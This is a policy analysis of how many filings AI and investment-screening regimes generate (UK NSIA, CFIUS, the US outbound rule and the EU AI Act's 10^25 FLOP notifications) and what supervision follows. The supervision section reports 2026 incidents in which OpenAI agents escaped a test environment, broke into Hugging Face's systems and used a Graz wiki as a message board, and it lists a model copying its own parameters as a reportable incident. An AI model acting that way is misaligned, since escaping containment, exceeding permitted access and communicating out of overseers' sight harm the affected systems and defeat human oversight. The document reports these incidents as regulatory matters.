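Filings rose 46% between 2023–24 and 2025–26, but final orders fell from 17 to nine in 2025–26. Dechert suggests the government may be becoming more selective. Another possible explanation is that companies are increasingly filing deals that don't need a filing, so the extra filings give the government little to act on.

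The fall in final orders, from 17 to nine, is weak evidence for either. There were only five in 2023–24, so the number has moved up and down without a clear trend. If the underlying rate had been the same in the last two years, a split at least this uneven would still happen about one time in six. Call-ins rose from 56 to 60 over the same two years.

The government reviewed 373 more filings in 2025–26 than in 2023–24 and called in 17 more. That is 4.6% of the additional filings, almost the same rate as for the earlier ones. The additional filings therefore seem to have been about as risky as the rest, since the share called in should have dropped if they were mostly unnecessary. This differs from American merger control, where in-depth reviews rose much less than filings did in 2021. The inference assumes that officials applied the same standard throughout, but the counts don't show whether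 they did.

Defense supplied about four-fifths of the total increase in filings over two years, while filings outside defense rose only about 15%. Defense accounted for 48% of filings in 2023–24, 56% in 2024–25 and, according to Knights' *The NSIA Annual Report*, 58% in 2025–26. Multiplying those shares by the number of filings that the unit accepted or rejected each year gives about 430, 640 and 740 defense filings. General nervousness about the law would probably have raised filings more evenly across sectors. Either more investment in defense companies or growing caution among defense lawyers would produce the concentration in defense.

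Over-filing probably still raises the number of filings every year, even if it doesn't explain the increase. A company that wrongly decides not to file ends up with a void deal and may face a penalty, so filing is the safer choice when it's unclear whether a deal is covered. According to ICAEW's *In security we trust*, lawyers in the City of London typically charge £5,000 for an opinion on that question, and preparing a filing can cost tens of thousands. The lawyer Paolo Palmigiano complains there that the unit won't give even informal guidance on whether a particular deal needs a filing.

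The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), its response to a consultation on the sector definitions, calls the defense definition deliberately broad and promises clearer guidance to reduce "unnecessary notifications". The law firm Mills & Reeve found that defense supplied 56% of filings in 2024–25 but only 36% of call-ins, and gives the broad rule and cautious businesses as possible explanations. It is hard to tell from the counts how much each contributes, but they need different remedies. Better guidance can stop companies from filing deals that the rule does not cover, while only a narrower rule can remove harmless deals that it does cover.

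Companies are far more selective when filing is voluntary. In 2024–25 the government called in 20 of 120 voluntary filings, or 17%, compared with 28 of 912 mandatory ones, or 3%. The comparison is not exact because voluntary filings involve different deals, often purchases of university research. It suggests, though, that most of the filings the government cleared were mandatory.

Vague definitions can cause under-filing as well as over-filing. In the same year, the government identified 60 deals that buyers had completed without the required approval, and it imposed no penalties. The most common reason for rejecting a filing was that the buyer had sent a voluntary one when the law required a mandatory one.

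The department predicted in 2020 that overcautious filings would surge at first and then fade as companies learned the rules. The surge did not appear. Judging from the totals, the government received only about 220 filings in the first three months, a yearly rate of roughly 900, and the rate then rose. An AI authority should not count on a busy first year followed by quieter ones, especially if its threshold stays fixed while the industry grows.

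An authority could also cut filings by exempting a group it trusts, but it might then miss deals that need action. Buyers with UK ties were involved in about 65% of the filings that the unit accepted in 2024–25, but also in 11 of the 17 final orders. Some of these buyers also had foreign ties, so it is unclear how many of those filings and orders an exemption for British buyers would have covered. An AI authority that exempted domestic developers would face the same problem.

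### What the AI definition caught

Filings in the AI sector are direct evidence of how a verbal definition of AI works in a filing rule, although they concern purchases of companies, not AI models. From January 2022 through March 2024 the government reviewed 214 mandatory or retrospective AI filings, about 95 a year, and called in 11 (5.1%), close to the 4.9% rate for all sectors. Sector rates ranged from 2.4% for synthetic biology to 15.2% for advanced robotics. A deal can count in several sectors, and the government may have called in some of the 11 for reasons unrelated to AI, so 5.1% is an upper estimate of how often AI itself was the concern.

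The definition still in force when the government opened its consultation in July 2025 covers companies that research AI, or that develop or produce goods, software or technology using it, for one of three purposes:

- identifying or tracking objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

The word "using" causes much of the difficulty. As AI spread, companies that had only licensed someone else's system could fall within the definition. For example, a company might qualify because its security software includes a bought-in AI component.

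The UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2025) proposed a new definition that would have dropped the three purposes and covered companies that met either of two conditions. Condition A was commissioning, developing, producing or modifying technology that uses an AI system, where either the system is not available to consumers or the aim is to create a system or change its capabilities or speed. Condition B was testing AI systems for safety, security, disinformation or dangerous capabilities. The draft would have excluded companies that only used consumer AI as an internal tool.

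The government estimated that this would reduce AI filings by one to ten a year, out of roughly 95. It based the estimate on the filings it was receiving from companies that licensed AI without developing it further. Those companies therefore made at most about a tenth of AI filings, even under a definition that many businesses considered too broad.

The draft could easily have increased filings instead. On a literal reading, a retailer that commissioned stock-management software built on a business-only AI system would have met Condition A despite posing no obvious security risk. Some of the 25 responses about the AI definition warned of unnecessary notifications. Some recommended a threshold based on computing power, and others asked for an explicit exemption for companies that license AI without developing it.

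In March 2026 the government agreed to narrow the definition further. Condition A will cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, which should exclude most companies that just use them. Routine changes and tests that a business carries out while installing AI will not count, and the government will reconsider which kinds of testing Condition B should cover. The listed changes do not include a compute threshold. The government planned to put the legislation to Parliament later in 2026, with an updated impact assessment.

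The reform as a whole will probably not reduce the unit's workload much. The government estimates that all the changes to the sector definitions, including new rules for water companies and data centers, will result in anywhere from ten fewer filings a year to 35 more. Taylor Wessing (2026) doubts that the changes will materially reduce filings. In 2025–26, filings rose by 181, more than five times the largest change the government expects from the reform.

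The length of a definition is also a poor guide to how many filings it will produce. Respondents found the synthetic biology rules long, complex and too broad, but the government reviewed only 42 mandatory or retrospective filings under them in the first 27 months. Few British companies work in that field, and far more do something with AI. An authority forecasting the filings from a capability threshold therefore has to estimate how many developers will meet the definition each year. The British forecast assumed the same number every year.

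## United States investment screening: short forms, long forms and a compute threshold

The United States also screens foreign purchases for national security risks, but it lets companies choose between a short form and a long one. Its records show how often the short form is enough. A newer American rule on investments abroad uses training compute to determine which deals need a filing, and the government published a forecast of the number of filings.

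The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal departments that the Treasury chairs. Filing is voluntary for most deals. It is mandatory for some investments in companies that make or develop critical technologies, and for some investments by buyers in which a foreign government has a substantial interest. Companies file voluntarily because clearance gives them a "safe harbor", meaning that the government will not normally reopen the deal. If a deal has not been cleared, CFIUS can review it years after it closes.

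CFIUS describes two ways to file in its annual report for 2025. The long form, called a notice, starts a review of up to 45 days. If CFIUS needs more time, it can open an investigation of up to 45 more days, plus 15 in extraordinary circumstances. It can then send the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide. The short form, called a declaration, gets an answer within 30 days. CFIUS can clear the deal, ask for a full notice, say that it cannot reach a conclusion, or start a review itself. Declarations are free, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *CFIUS at 50* (2026).

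### The 2025 funnel

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, made up of 140 declarations and 207 notices.

| Outcome, 2025 | Number | Share of that form |
|---|---|---|
| **Declarations** | 140 | |
| Cleared | 92 | 66% |
| Asked to file a notice | 36 | 26% |
| No conclusion | 11 | 8% |
| Withdrawn | 1 | 1% |
| **Notices** | 207 | |
| Investigated | 114 | 55% |
| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 | 25% |
| Withdrawn and abandoned | 10 | 5% |
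| Cleared with a mitigation agreement | 15 | 7% |
| Decided by the President | 2 | 1% |

The rows for notices overlap, because most companies that withdrew did so during an investigation. A mitigation agreement sets conditions on the deal, such as keeping certain data in the United States. Seven of the ten abandoned deals ended because either CFIUS found no conditions that would remove the risk or the companies rejected the conditions it proposed. The other three ended for commercial reasons.

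An investigation rate of 55% is far above the 2.1% of American mergers that drew a Second Request and the 4.4% of British filings that the government called in. One reason is that companies mostly choose whether to file, so they tend not to file harmless deals, as with voluntary filings in Britain. Another is that the law requires an investigation of deals involving critical infrastructure or foreign government control unless CFIUS determines that they will not harm national security.

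The rate also depends on how much the staff can finish in the first stage. After Congress lengthened that stage from 30 days to 45, the rate fell from 69% in 2018 to 49% in 2019. Other things also changed in those years, but an authority with a very short first deadline should expect to escalate some cases only because time ran out.

As in Britain, officials also look for deals that nobody filed. Steptoe reports that CFIUS identified thousands of possible cases in 2025, looked into 90, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine. Finding missed cases takes a lot of screening and produces very few filings, and filing counts don't include this work.

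### What a short form saves

Congress introduced declarations in 2018. At first only certain deals qualified, but since February 2020 any deal can use one.

| Year | Declarations | Cleared | No conclusion | Asked to file a notice | Share asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 5 | 25% |
| 2019 | 94 | 35 | 32 | 26 | 28% |
| 2020 | 126 | 81 | 16 | 28 | 22% |
| 2021 | 164 | 120 | 12 | 30 | 18% |
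| 2022 | 154 | 90 | 14 | 50 | 32% |
| 2023 | 109 | 83 | 6 | 20 | 18% |
| 2024 | 116 | 91 | 7 | 17 | 15% |
| 2025 | 140 | 92 | 11 | 36 | 26% |

In 2018 and 2019, when the short form was new, CFIUS cleared only 37 of 114 declarations, and it most often told companies that it could not reach a conclusion. The form itself may not have been the main problem, because the deals that qualified in those years were probably more sensitive than average.

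Over the eight years, CFIUS asked for a notice in 23% of cases. The work that a short form saves can be estimated by treating the work on a long form as 1. If a short form takes a fraction *s* of that work, and a fraction *q* of its users must then file the long form as well, the average work per case is:

> average work = s + q

Suppose, for illustration, that a declaration takes a fifth of the work of a notice. At the 2025 rate, when 26% of declarations were followed by a notice, the average work per declaration would be 0.20 + 0.26 = 0.46 of a notice, a saving of 54%. The saving would be 48% at the 2022 rate of 32%, and 65% at the 2024 rate of 15%. If a declaration took half the work of a notice, the saving in 2025 would be only 24%, and if it took more than 74%, the short form would add work overall. These figures slightly understate the saving, because staff can reuse some of the work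 on a declaration for the notice that follows.

A short form can cut the work by half but barely reduce the average waiting time. Suppose a deal cleared by declaration in 30 days would otherwise have cleared by notice in 45. In 2025, about 74% of companies that filed declarations avoided a second filing and would have saved 15 days each, while 26% would have lost 30 days because their notice started a month late. The average saving would have been 0.74 × 15 − 0.26 × 30, or about three days. That saving disappears if the companies that got no conclusion also filed a notice.

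These averages apply only to the kinds of deals that are filed as declarations. Chinese investors, whose deals get the closest scrutiny, accounted for 14% of notices from 2023 through 2025 but less than 3% of declarations. If CFIUS required every company to start with a declaration, it would probably have to ask for a notice much more often than it does now.

HSF Kramer points out that declarations rose by 24, or 21%, in 2025, while clearances rose only from 91 to 92. Requests for a notice rose by 19, and declarations that ended with no conclusion rose by four. The firm suggests that CFIUS may have become more selective, or that government shutdowns left it short of staff time. Companies may also have tried the short form on harder deals. The 2025 clearance rate is within the range of earlier years, though, so 2024 may have been unusual.

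The short form (a declaration) does not seem to have reduced the number of long forms (notices). Companies filed an average of 213 notices a year from 2016 through 2018 and 216 a year from 2023 through 2025. In the later period they also filed an average of 122 declarations a year. Without the short form, some of those deals might have produced notices, since the 2018 law also widened CFIUS's powers, but others would probably never have reached CFIUS. Only 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were mandatory.

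If an AI authority offers a free short form that gives some legal protection, it should expect companies to file even when the law does not require it. It should also design the short form so that the answers carry over to the long form, since a quarter of short-form filers may need both.

### One deal, several filings

Filings rose 7% in 2025, from 325 to 347, but the number of deals probably did not rise. When 45 or 90 days is not enough to settle the conditions for a deal, the companies can withdraw their notice and file it again, which restarts the review period. CFIUS counts the new notice as a separate filing, and it also counts a deal twice if a declaration leads to a notice.

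Morgan Lewis' *More Filings, Not More Certainty* (2026) estimates the number of distinct deals by subtracting the 37 notices that companies filed again within 2025 and the 36 declarations that led to a request for a notice:

> 347 − 37 − 36 = 274 distinct transactions

The equivalent figure for 2024 was about 277, so the number of deals fell slightly while filings rose. The estimate assumes that every company asked for a notice sent one the same year. It also includes deals that companies first filed in 2024 and refiled in 2025, so adding up several years would still count some deals twice.

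Refiling also distorts country rankings. China filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, ahead of Japan with 23, the United Arab Emirates with 18 and Canada with 15. But Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada had the most distinct deals, so China must have had no more than 15, and more than half of its notices were repeat filings.

The escalation rate is also lower when counted by distinct deal. Up to 37 of the 114 investigations may have been second investigations of the same deal, so CFIUS investigated between 77 and 114 distinct deals. That is 28% to 42% of the 274, compared with 55% of notices. Only 24 deals, or about 9% of distinct deals, ended with a mitigation agreement, a presidential decision or abandonment over security concerns.

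CFIUS says that it cleared 67% of covered transactions within the 30 days for declarations or the first 45 days for notices, but it is unclear how it calculated this. About 182 of the 347 filings, or 52%, were cleared in that time. CFIUS may have divided 182 by the 274 distinct deals, which gives 66%. It may instead have counted all 233 filings that did not go to investigation, including declarations for which it asked for a notice, which gives 67% of the 347 filings.

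A refiled notice needs little new intake work, but it keeps staff on the in-depth review for weeks or months longer than the legal deadline suggests. An AI authority will face the same problem if a developer has to report one model several times, so it should give each model a permanent number and publish the count of models next to the count of filings.

### When the clock stops

CFIUS's official processing times for 2025 averaged 45.4 days for cases closed in review and 82.8 days for cases closed in investigation. These averages exclude days when Congress had not funded the government, because the law suspends CFIUS's deadlines during a funding lapse.

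CFIUS says the suspensions totaled more than 120 days, most of them in 2026. A government-wide funding lapse lasted 43 days, from October 1 to November 12, 2025. A brief lapse followed from January 31 to February 3, 2026. Then part of the Department of Homeland Security went without funds from February 14 to April 30, which Latham & Watkins' *6 Key Takeaways From the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* counts as 75 days. That last lapse affected only one member of the committee, but it stopped the clock on every case.

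A notice that CFIUS accepted on the last day of 2025 and that needed the full 90 days would have taken nearly 170 because of the two funding lapses in 2026, though the official statistics would still show 90. CFIUS also could not accept new filings as usual during the lapses. When several departments run an authority together, a funding shortfall at one of them can therefore slow the whole process.

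At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements, down from 242 a year earlier. It ended 23 during the year, so it must have added about 15. At those rates, an agreement lasts roughly ten years, and CFIUS monitors about 16 agreements for each one it adds in a year. Site visits fell from 79 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, or from about one for every three agreements to one for every six. Kirkland & Ellis think the funding lapses explain the fall better than any change in policy. Site visits have no legal deadline, so they are easy to postpone when staff are short.

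This is one of the few records that provide any evidence about the supervision term in the workload formula. AI models are unlikely to stay in use for ten years, so their ratio of stock to flow should be lower, but it could still be well above one.

### An investment rule with a compute threshold

CFIUS reviews foreign investment in the United States. Since January 2, 2025, a separate Treasury program has covered American investments in companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI and are either Chinese-owned or located in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The program requires investors to report some of these deals to the Treasury and prohibits others.

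For AI, the rule combines compute thresholds with descriptions of use:

| What the Chinese company develops | What the American investor must do |
|---|---|
| An AI system trained with more than 10^25 operations | Not invest |
| An AI system trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA | Not invest |
| An AI system only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that the company intends for such use | Not invest |
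| Any other AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations, or for certain listed uses such as controlling robots | Notify the Treasury |

The notification threshold of 10^23 operations is a hundredth of the one in the EU's AI Act. Using the earlier figure for the A100 chip, reaching it would take about 530 chips running for a week. The investor has 30 days after completing the deal to notify the Treasury, which does not have to approve the deal. In that respect the rule resembles the AI Act more than merger control.

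The investor must file, rather than the company that trained the model. Investors must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry" into what the company does, including how much compute it has used. Filings are also counted by deal, so one model could produce ten filings if it has ten American investors, or none if it has no American investors. Some investments need two filings, because an investor who buys a right to shares must notify again when converting it.

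In its final rule, the Treasury Department (2024) set the ban threshold for general AI systems at 10^25 operations, after proposing 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 as options. Several commenters preferred 10^26, and one noted that some widely available commercial models had already used 10^25. The Treasury looked at how many models existed at 10^23, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations and where they came from. It said it chose 10^25 because that threshold, together with the lower one for biological data, covered a number of models from China whose scale and ability mattered for national security.

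One commenter wanted the Treasury to require only notifications for biological models, partly because filings would help the government learn about these models. The Treasury chose a ban instead, so it will receive fewer filings about the models that worry it most.

The Treasury also tried to exclude trivial cases. A company does not trigger the ban merely by adapting someone else's AI model strictly for its own internal, non-commercial use, unless that use is on a short list of sensitive ones. After years of complaints, Britain reached a similar position on companies that only use AI.

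Commenters requested two services that would have required more staff, but the Treasury left both out of the rule. It rejected a licensing system for individual deals because reviewing them one by one would take too much time and money. It also declined to give advisory opinions on whether a particular deal was covered, which it considered an inefficient use of its investment security staff.

### The Treasury's estimate of filings

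The Treasury started from PitchBook, a commercial database of investments. From about 2021 to 2023, PitchBook listed 318 deals by 180 American investors in Chinese companies working on chips, AI and quantum technology. That is an average of 106 deals and 60 investors a year.

Because the database probably missed relevant deals, the Treasury multiplied the averages. In the proposed rule it doubled them to 212 deals and 120 investors. Commenters objected that the estimate left out investments other than share purchases, and one said the true impact would be at least ten times greater. In the final rule the Treasury tripled the averages, which gave 318 deals and 180 investors a year. The yearly estimate equals the three-year count only because the multiplier happened to be three.

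Neither multiplier is based on data. The Treasury calls 106 a lower bound, but the true number of filings could be lower, because PitchBook sorts companies by sector and many Chinese AI companies may not have trained any model with more than 10^23 operations. The 318 figure assumes that every deal needs a notification, but the rule bans some deals. The number could instead be higher, because the database leaves out joint ventures and some loans that the rule covers. Deals from 2021 to 2023 may also be a poor guide to later years, especially since the rule gives investors a reason to avoid such investments.

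The British forecast had a similar weakness because it also relied on commercial databases and sector codes. The Treasury could have improved its estimate by checking a sample of the 106 deals a year against the actual definitions. If 40 of 100 sampled deals had needed a notification, the starting figure would have been about 42 a year, before any allowance for missing deals.

The estimate of company time depends directly on the number of deals:

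| Task | Hours per deal | Hours for 318 deals |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the rule | 10 | 3,180 |
| Extra checks and record-keeping | up to 40 | 12,720 |
| Preparing and sending the notification | 50 | 15,900 |
| Total | 100 | 31,800 |

That is about 21 people working full time, at a cost of $4.2 million to $9.2 million. The Treasury Department's paperwork statement, *Outbound Investment Notifications*, gives a slightly lower range of 50 to 90 hours per notification.

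Raising the estimate from 212 to 318 deals increased the cost to companies by half but left the government's cost unchanged, because the Treasury did not calculate its own costs per filing. It expected to spend $4 million to $8 million to build computer systems, $2 million to $3 million a year to maintain them, and less than $2 million on staff in the first year. A fixed cost makes sense if staff only log the filings. Even at an assumed ten hours each, 318 filings would take about two people for a year.

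Staff seem to be doing more than that. Foreign Investment Watch reported that the Treasury was contacting venture capital and private equity firms about deals the rule might cover. One lawyer confirmed to the publication that officials were also sending questions about notifications investors had already submitted. If officials follow up on most filings, the Treasury's workload will grow with the number of deals after all. Checking the forecast would require a yearly count of notifications, like the one the British government publishes for its own law.

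### Changes under the 2025 law

In December 2025 Congress passed the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, which gave the program its own legal basis. The law adds supercomputing and hypersonic systems to the program and extends it to countries including Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The Treasury has until March 2027 to issue new regulations, according to HSF Kramer's *Codifying the Outbound Investment Security Program* (2026). Until then the existing rule and its compute thresholds apply, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *New Guidance Issued and Changes Underway for US Outbound Investment Regime*.

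The Treasury published its proposal on October 22, 2026, with comments due December 7. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) says the proposal would ban American investments in Chinese companies that develop any AI system. If the final rule keeps that ban, the distinction between 10^23 and 10^25 operations will no longer matter for these investments. *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026) says the proposal would cover only investments above $50,000 and exclude many financial ones, including stock purchases.

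The number of filings could rise or fall. Covering more countries and technologies would add notifications, while the broader AI ban would remove those that investors now send about models between the two thresholds. Investors could still ask for an exemption in the national interest, and a senior official would have to decide each request. Officials would also have to look for banned deals without filings, so the Treasury could receive fewer AI notifications and still need more staff.

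## The European Union's 10^25 FLOP notification rule

The EU's AI Act requires developers to file once per model, so the number of filings depends largely on what the European Commission treats as one model and which compute it counts toward that model's total. The American investment rule instead applies to deals, so its number of filings depends on how many investors a developer has.

The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act mainly by postponing other parts of it, seems to have left the notification procedure unchanged. The consolidated text of Article 52, which the European Commission dates to July 27, 2026, marks no amendments, and the two-week deadline has the same wording as in 2025. The rules for high-risk AI systems now start on December 2, 2027, or on August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing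 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### How a model is classified

A model with high-impact capabilities, which "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", is a systemic-risk model whatever its training compute. But its developer has to notify the Commission only if the model meets a measurable condition for presuming that it has them. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), there were only two such conditions: training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and a large enough modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can add benchmarks or move the compute threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it adopts itself. Without one, a highly capable new model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP requires no filing.

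The two-week filing period can begin before training does. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total training compute before they start pre-training, the first stage, in which the model learns from general data. A developer whose estimate is above 10^25 FLOP then has two weeks to file. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking its compute and file once it knows the total will cross the threshold. Some filings will therefore concern models that don't exist yet, and a few may concern runs that the developer later cancels.

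The filing can be very short. It must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer arrived at the number. The estimate may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that estimates 8 × 10^24 in good faith might have used 1.04 × 10^25 and never file. The FTC's long merger form took companies an estimated 105 hours, and the EU filing should take far less.

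A developer that also argues its model poses no systemic risk bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. Officials then judge whether the model is among the most advanced at the time of filing, partly by how far its compute exceeds the threshold. Safeguards don't count in the developer's favor, because the European Commission treats them as a way to manage systemic risk, not as proof that there is none. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, hear its response and give it access to the file.

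Article 52 sets no deadline for this decision. The developer must meet all the duties of a systemic-risk developer while it waits, so a slow answer burdens the developer more than the public. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the developer learns of the decision, but the developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

Developers will probably argue for exemptions more often. The 10^25 threshold is fixed, but what the Commission counts as "the most advanced models" can change. As the largest training runs grow, a model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP falls further behind the leaders, which strengthens its developer's case for an exemption. Both the number of filings and the share that need a reasoned legal decision could rise unless the Commission raises the threshold.

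The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts that first met shortly before enforcement began. The duties start when the developer learns of the decision. If the developer should have filed and did not, the duties apply from the day the model met the condition, and the developer may also face a fine. A developer that never had to file can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, and again six months after each refusal, if it has new reasons. One designated model could therefore produce up to two formal requests a year.

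### Which compute counts

To decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, for which the rough threshold is 10^23 FLOP, the Commission counts only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. For the 10^25 threshold it counts nearly everything that made the model more capable, with some exceptions:

| Counts toward 10^25 | Does not count |
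|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Tests of the finished or unfinished model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that anyone can access |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Training a "parent" model that the new one learns to imitate |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers |
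| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

The exception for parent models probably removes the most filings. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, the parent. In a hypothetical case, training the parent takes 5 × 10^25 FLOP, generating its outputs takes 1 × 10^24, and training the small model takes 2 × 10^24. The small model's total excludes the parent's training, so it is 3 × 10^24, well below the threshold, although the small model may have learned much of what the parent can do.

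Narrow models are also outside the rule. The European Commission gives as examples models that can only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech. Its examples use 10^24 FLOP, but the reasoning does not depend on the amount of compute. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably fall outside too, although the American investment rule sets a lower compute threshold for such models.

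Developers may estimate their compute in any way that is accurate enough. The guidelines describe one method based on hardware and one based on the model's design:

> compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × average utilization
>
> compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The guidelines' example for the first formula uses an NVIDIA H100 chip with an assumed peak of 989 trillion operations a second, running at 50% utilization. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks. The second formula works only for some common types of language model. By that formula, a model with 100 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP after training on about 17 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

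### When a second company has to file

Many companies adapt models that others developed, and the Commission would receive a huge number of filings if every adaptation needed its own. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a company takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that a model modified this much is one too, and the company that modified it must notify the Commission.

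A company adapting a model often cannot find out or estimate how much compute the original took. For a systemic-risk model, the limit is then a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, a third of it would be 2 × 10^25, six times as high. Developers that keep their compute secret therefore make it more likely that companies adapting their models will have to file.

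The rule can also treat the same training differently depending on who does it. Suppose a model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If its own developer adds another 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25 and the developer must notify. If a different company adds the same amount, the addition is less than a third of the original compute (about 2.7 × 10^24), so by the rule of thumb nobody has to file.

In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications met the test, but that the number might rise as companies used more compute on them. It called the test forward-looking and said it might change its approach.

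If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out any use of its model in the EU, but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company becomes responsible for the model and takes on the duty to notify.

### One training run, many releases

Developers usually release several versions of a model. The European Commission counts everything a developer makes from one large pre-training run as a single model, whether the work happens before or after release. A developer that does two such runs in a year and releases four versions from each therefore files twice, not eight times.

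Ten such developers would send the Commission 20 filings instead of 80. At the 50 intake hours per filing assumed in the earlier invented example, that would save 3,000 hours, or two staff. The overall saving is smaller, because each supervised model would consist of four releases that officials may have to follow.

Filing counts will also be a poor measure of how fast capabilities are changing. A legal commentary, Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), notes that developers nearly always produce a leading model by upgrading an existing one, through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), rather than training from scratch. A model could therefore become much more capable without a new notification. The developer would have to reassess the risks, but the Commission would learn of the change only from the developer's other reports or by asking.

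It is unclear whether a distilled model counts as part of its parent model or as a separate one. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, but their annex gives a distilled model its own compute total, as if it were separate. If it is part of its parent, the parent's filing covers it and the systemic-risk duties apply. If it is separate, it will often fall below the threshold, and its developer will owe none of those duties for it. The number of filings is the same in both cases, but the first requires more supervision.

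An authority that counts by training run should also publish the number of releases, or readers will underestimate its work.

### The first year of notifications

The duty to notify began on August 2, 2025. The Commission expected developers already training or planning a model above the threshold, for later release in the EU, to file by August 16. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line with the Act. If that includes notification, a second wave of filings could come in summer 2027, though developers will have withdrawn some of the older models by then.

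By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published the number of notifications it had received or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires. Its account of the first year, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, gives no numbers. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" in which the AI Office discussed with developers how they assess and reduce risks. Article 52 sets no date for the first list and lets the Commission protect trade secrets, but that would hardly prevent it from publishing a total.

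Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission declined in September to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. A published list would have answered part of that question.

The best-known figure from the first weeks of enforcement is the "more than 30" companies that reportedly received formal information requests in late August 2026, but it does not count notifications. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which draws on an interview with the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and separately asked some developers of the most advanced models about security and safety. Virkkunen did not say how many developers were asked about security and safety.

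The copyright rules apply to general-purpose models of any size, including those far below 10^25 FLOP. Virkkunen said that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. The 30 or so companies are therefore the ones the Commission thought were behind on copyright, out of an unknown number of developers.

Other accounts combine the two sets. Cornelißen gives "more than 30" requests in total, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives "dozens". Huxiu lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients, but the Commission has not published the recipients' names. According to a report that Cornelißen cites, most requests went to companies that were not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers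 under the Act, describes letters that contained additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models. The Office must therefore have identified some of those developers, but the number is unknown.

The copyright requests also create work for the Office that is unrelated to the 10^25 threshold, so a staffing plan based only on notifications would omit it.

Outsiders also cannot check whether every developer that should have filed did so. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who warn that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including claims about compute.

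### Supervision after the filing

The AI Act's duties last as long as a model is in use. From the start of pre-training, the developer of a systemic-risk model must continuously assess and reduce its risks and protect it against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay. According to the European Commission, these include a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's systems. The AI Office must check that developers do all this. It also handles complaints from companies that build on the models, and it has run a channel for whistleblowers since the summer of 2026.

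In 2026 incidents produced a lot of this work in a short time, and a count of notifications would include none of it. OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On September 5 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that the company had submitted an incident report. By September 10, according to Cornelißen, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered the incidents. By late November, Uuk reports, the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and what they had changed in response.

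The Office can also evaluate models. Draft procedural rules would let the Commission demand access to a model's source code, its parameters and the computers that run it, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. An evaluation with that much access would take far longer than reading a notification.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points to a mechanism, closely resembling one in EU competition law, that lets a developer offer commitments to address a systemic risk. The Commission can make these binding and close the matter, but someone then has to check that the developer complies. CFIUS monitors about 16 similar agreements for each one it adds in a year, so even a few commitments a year could become a large part of the Office's supervision work.

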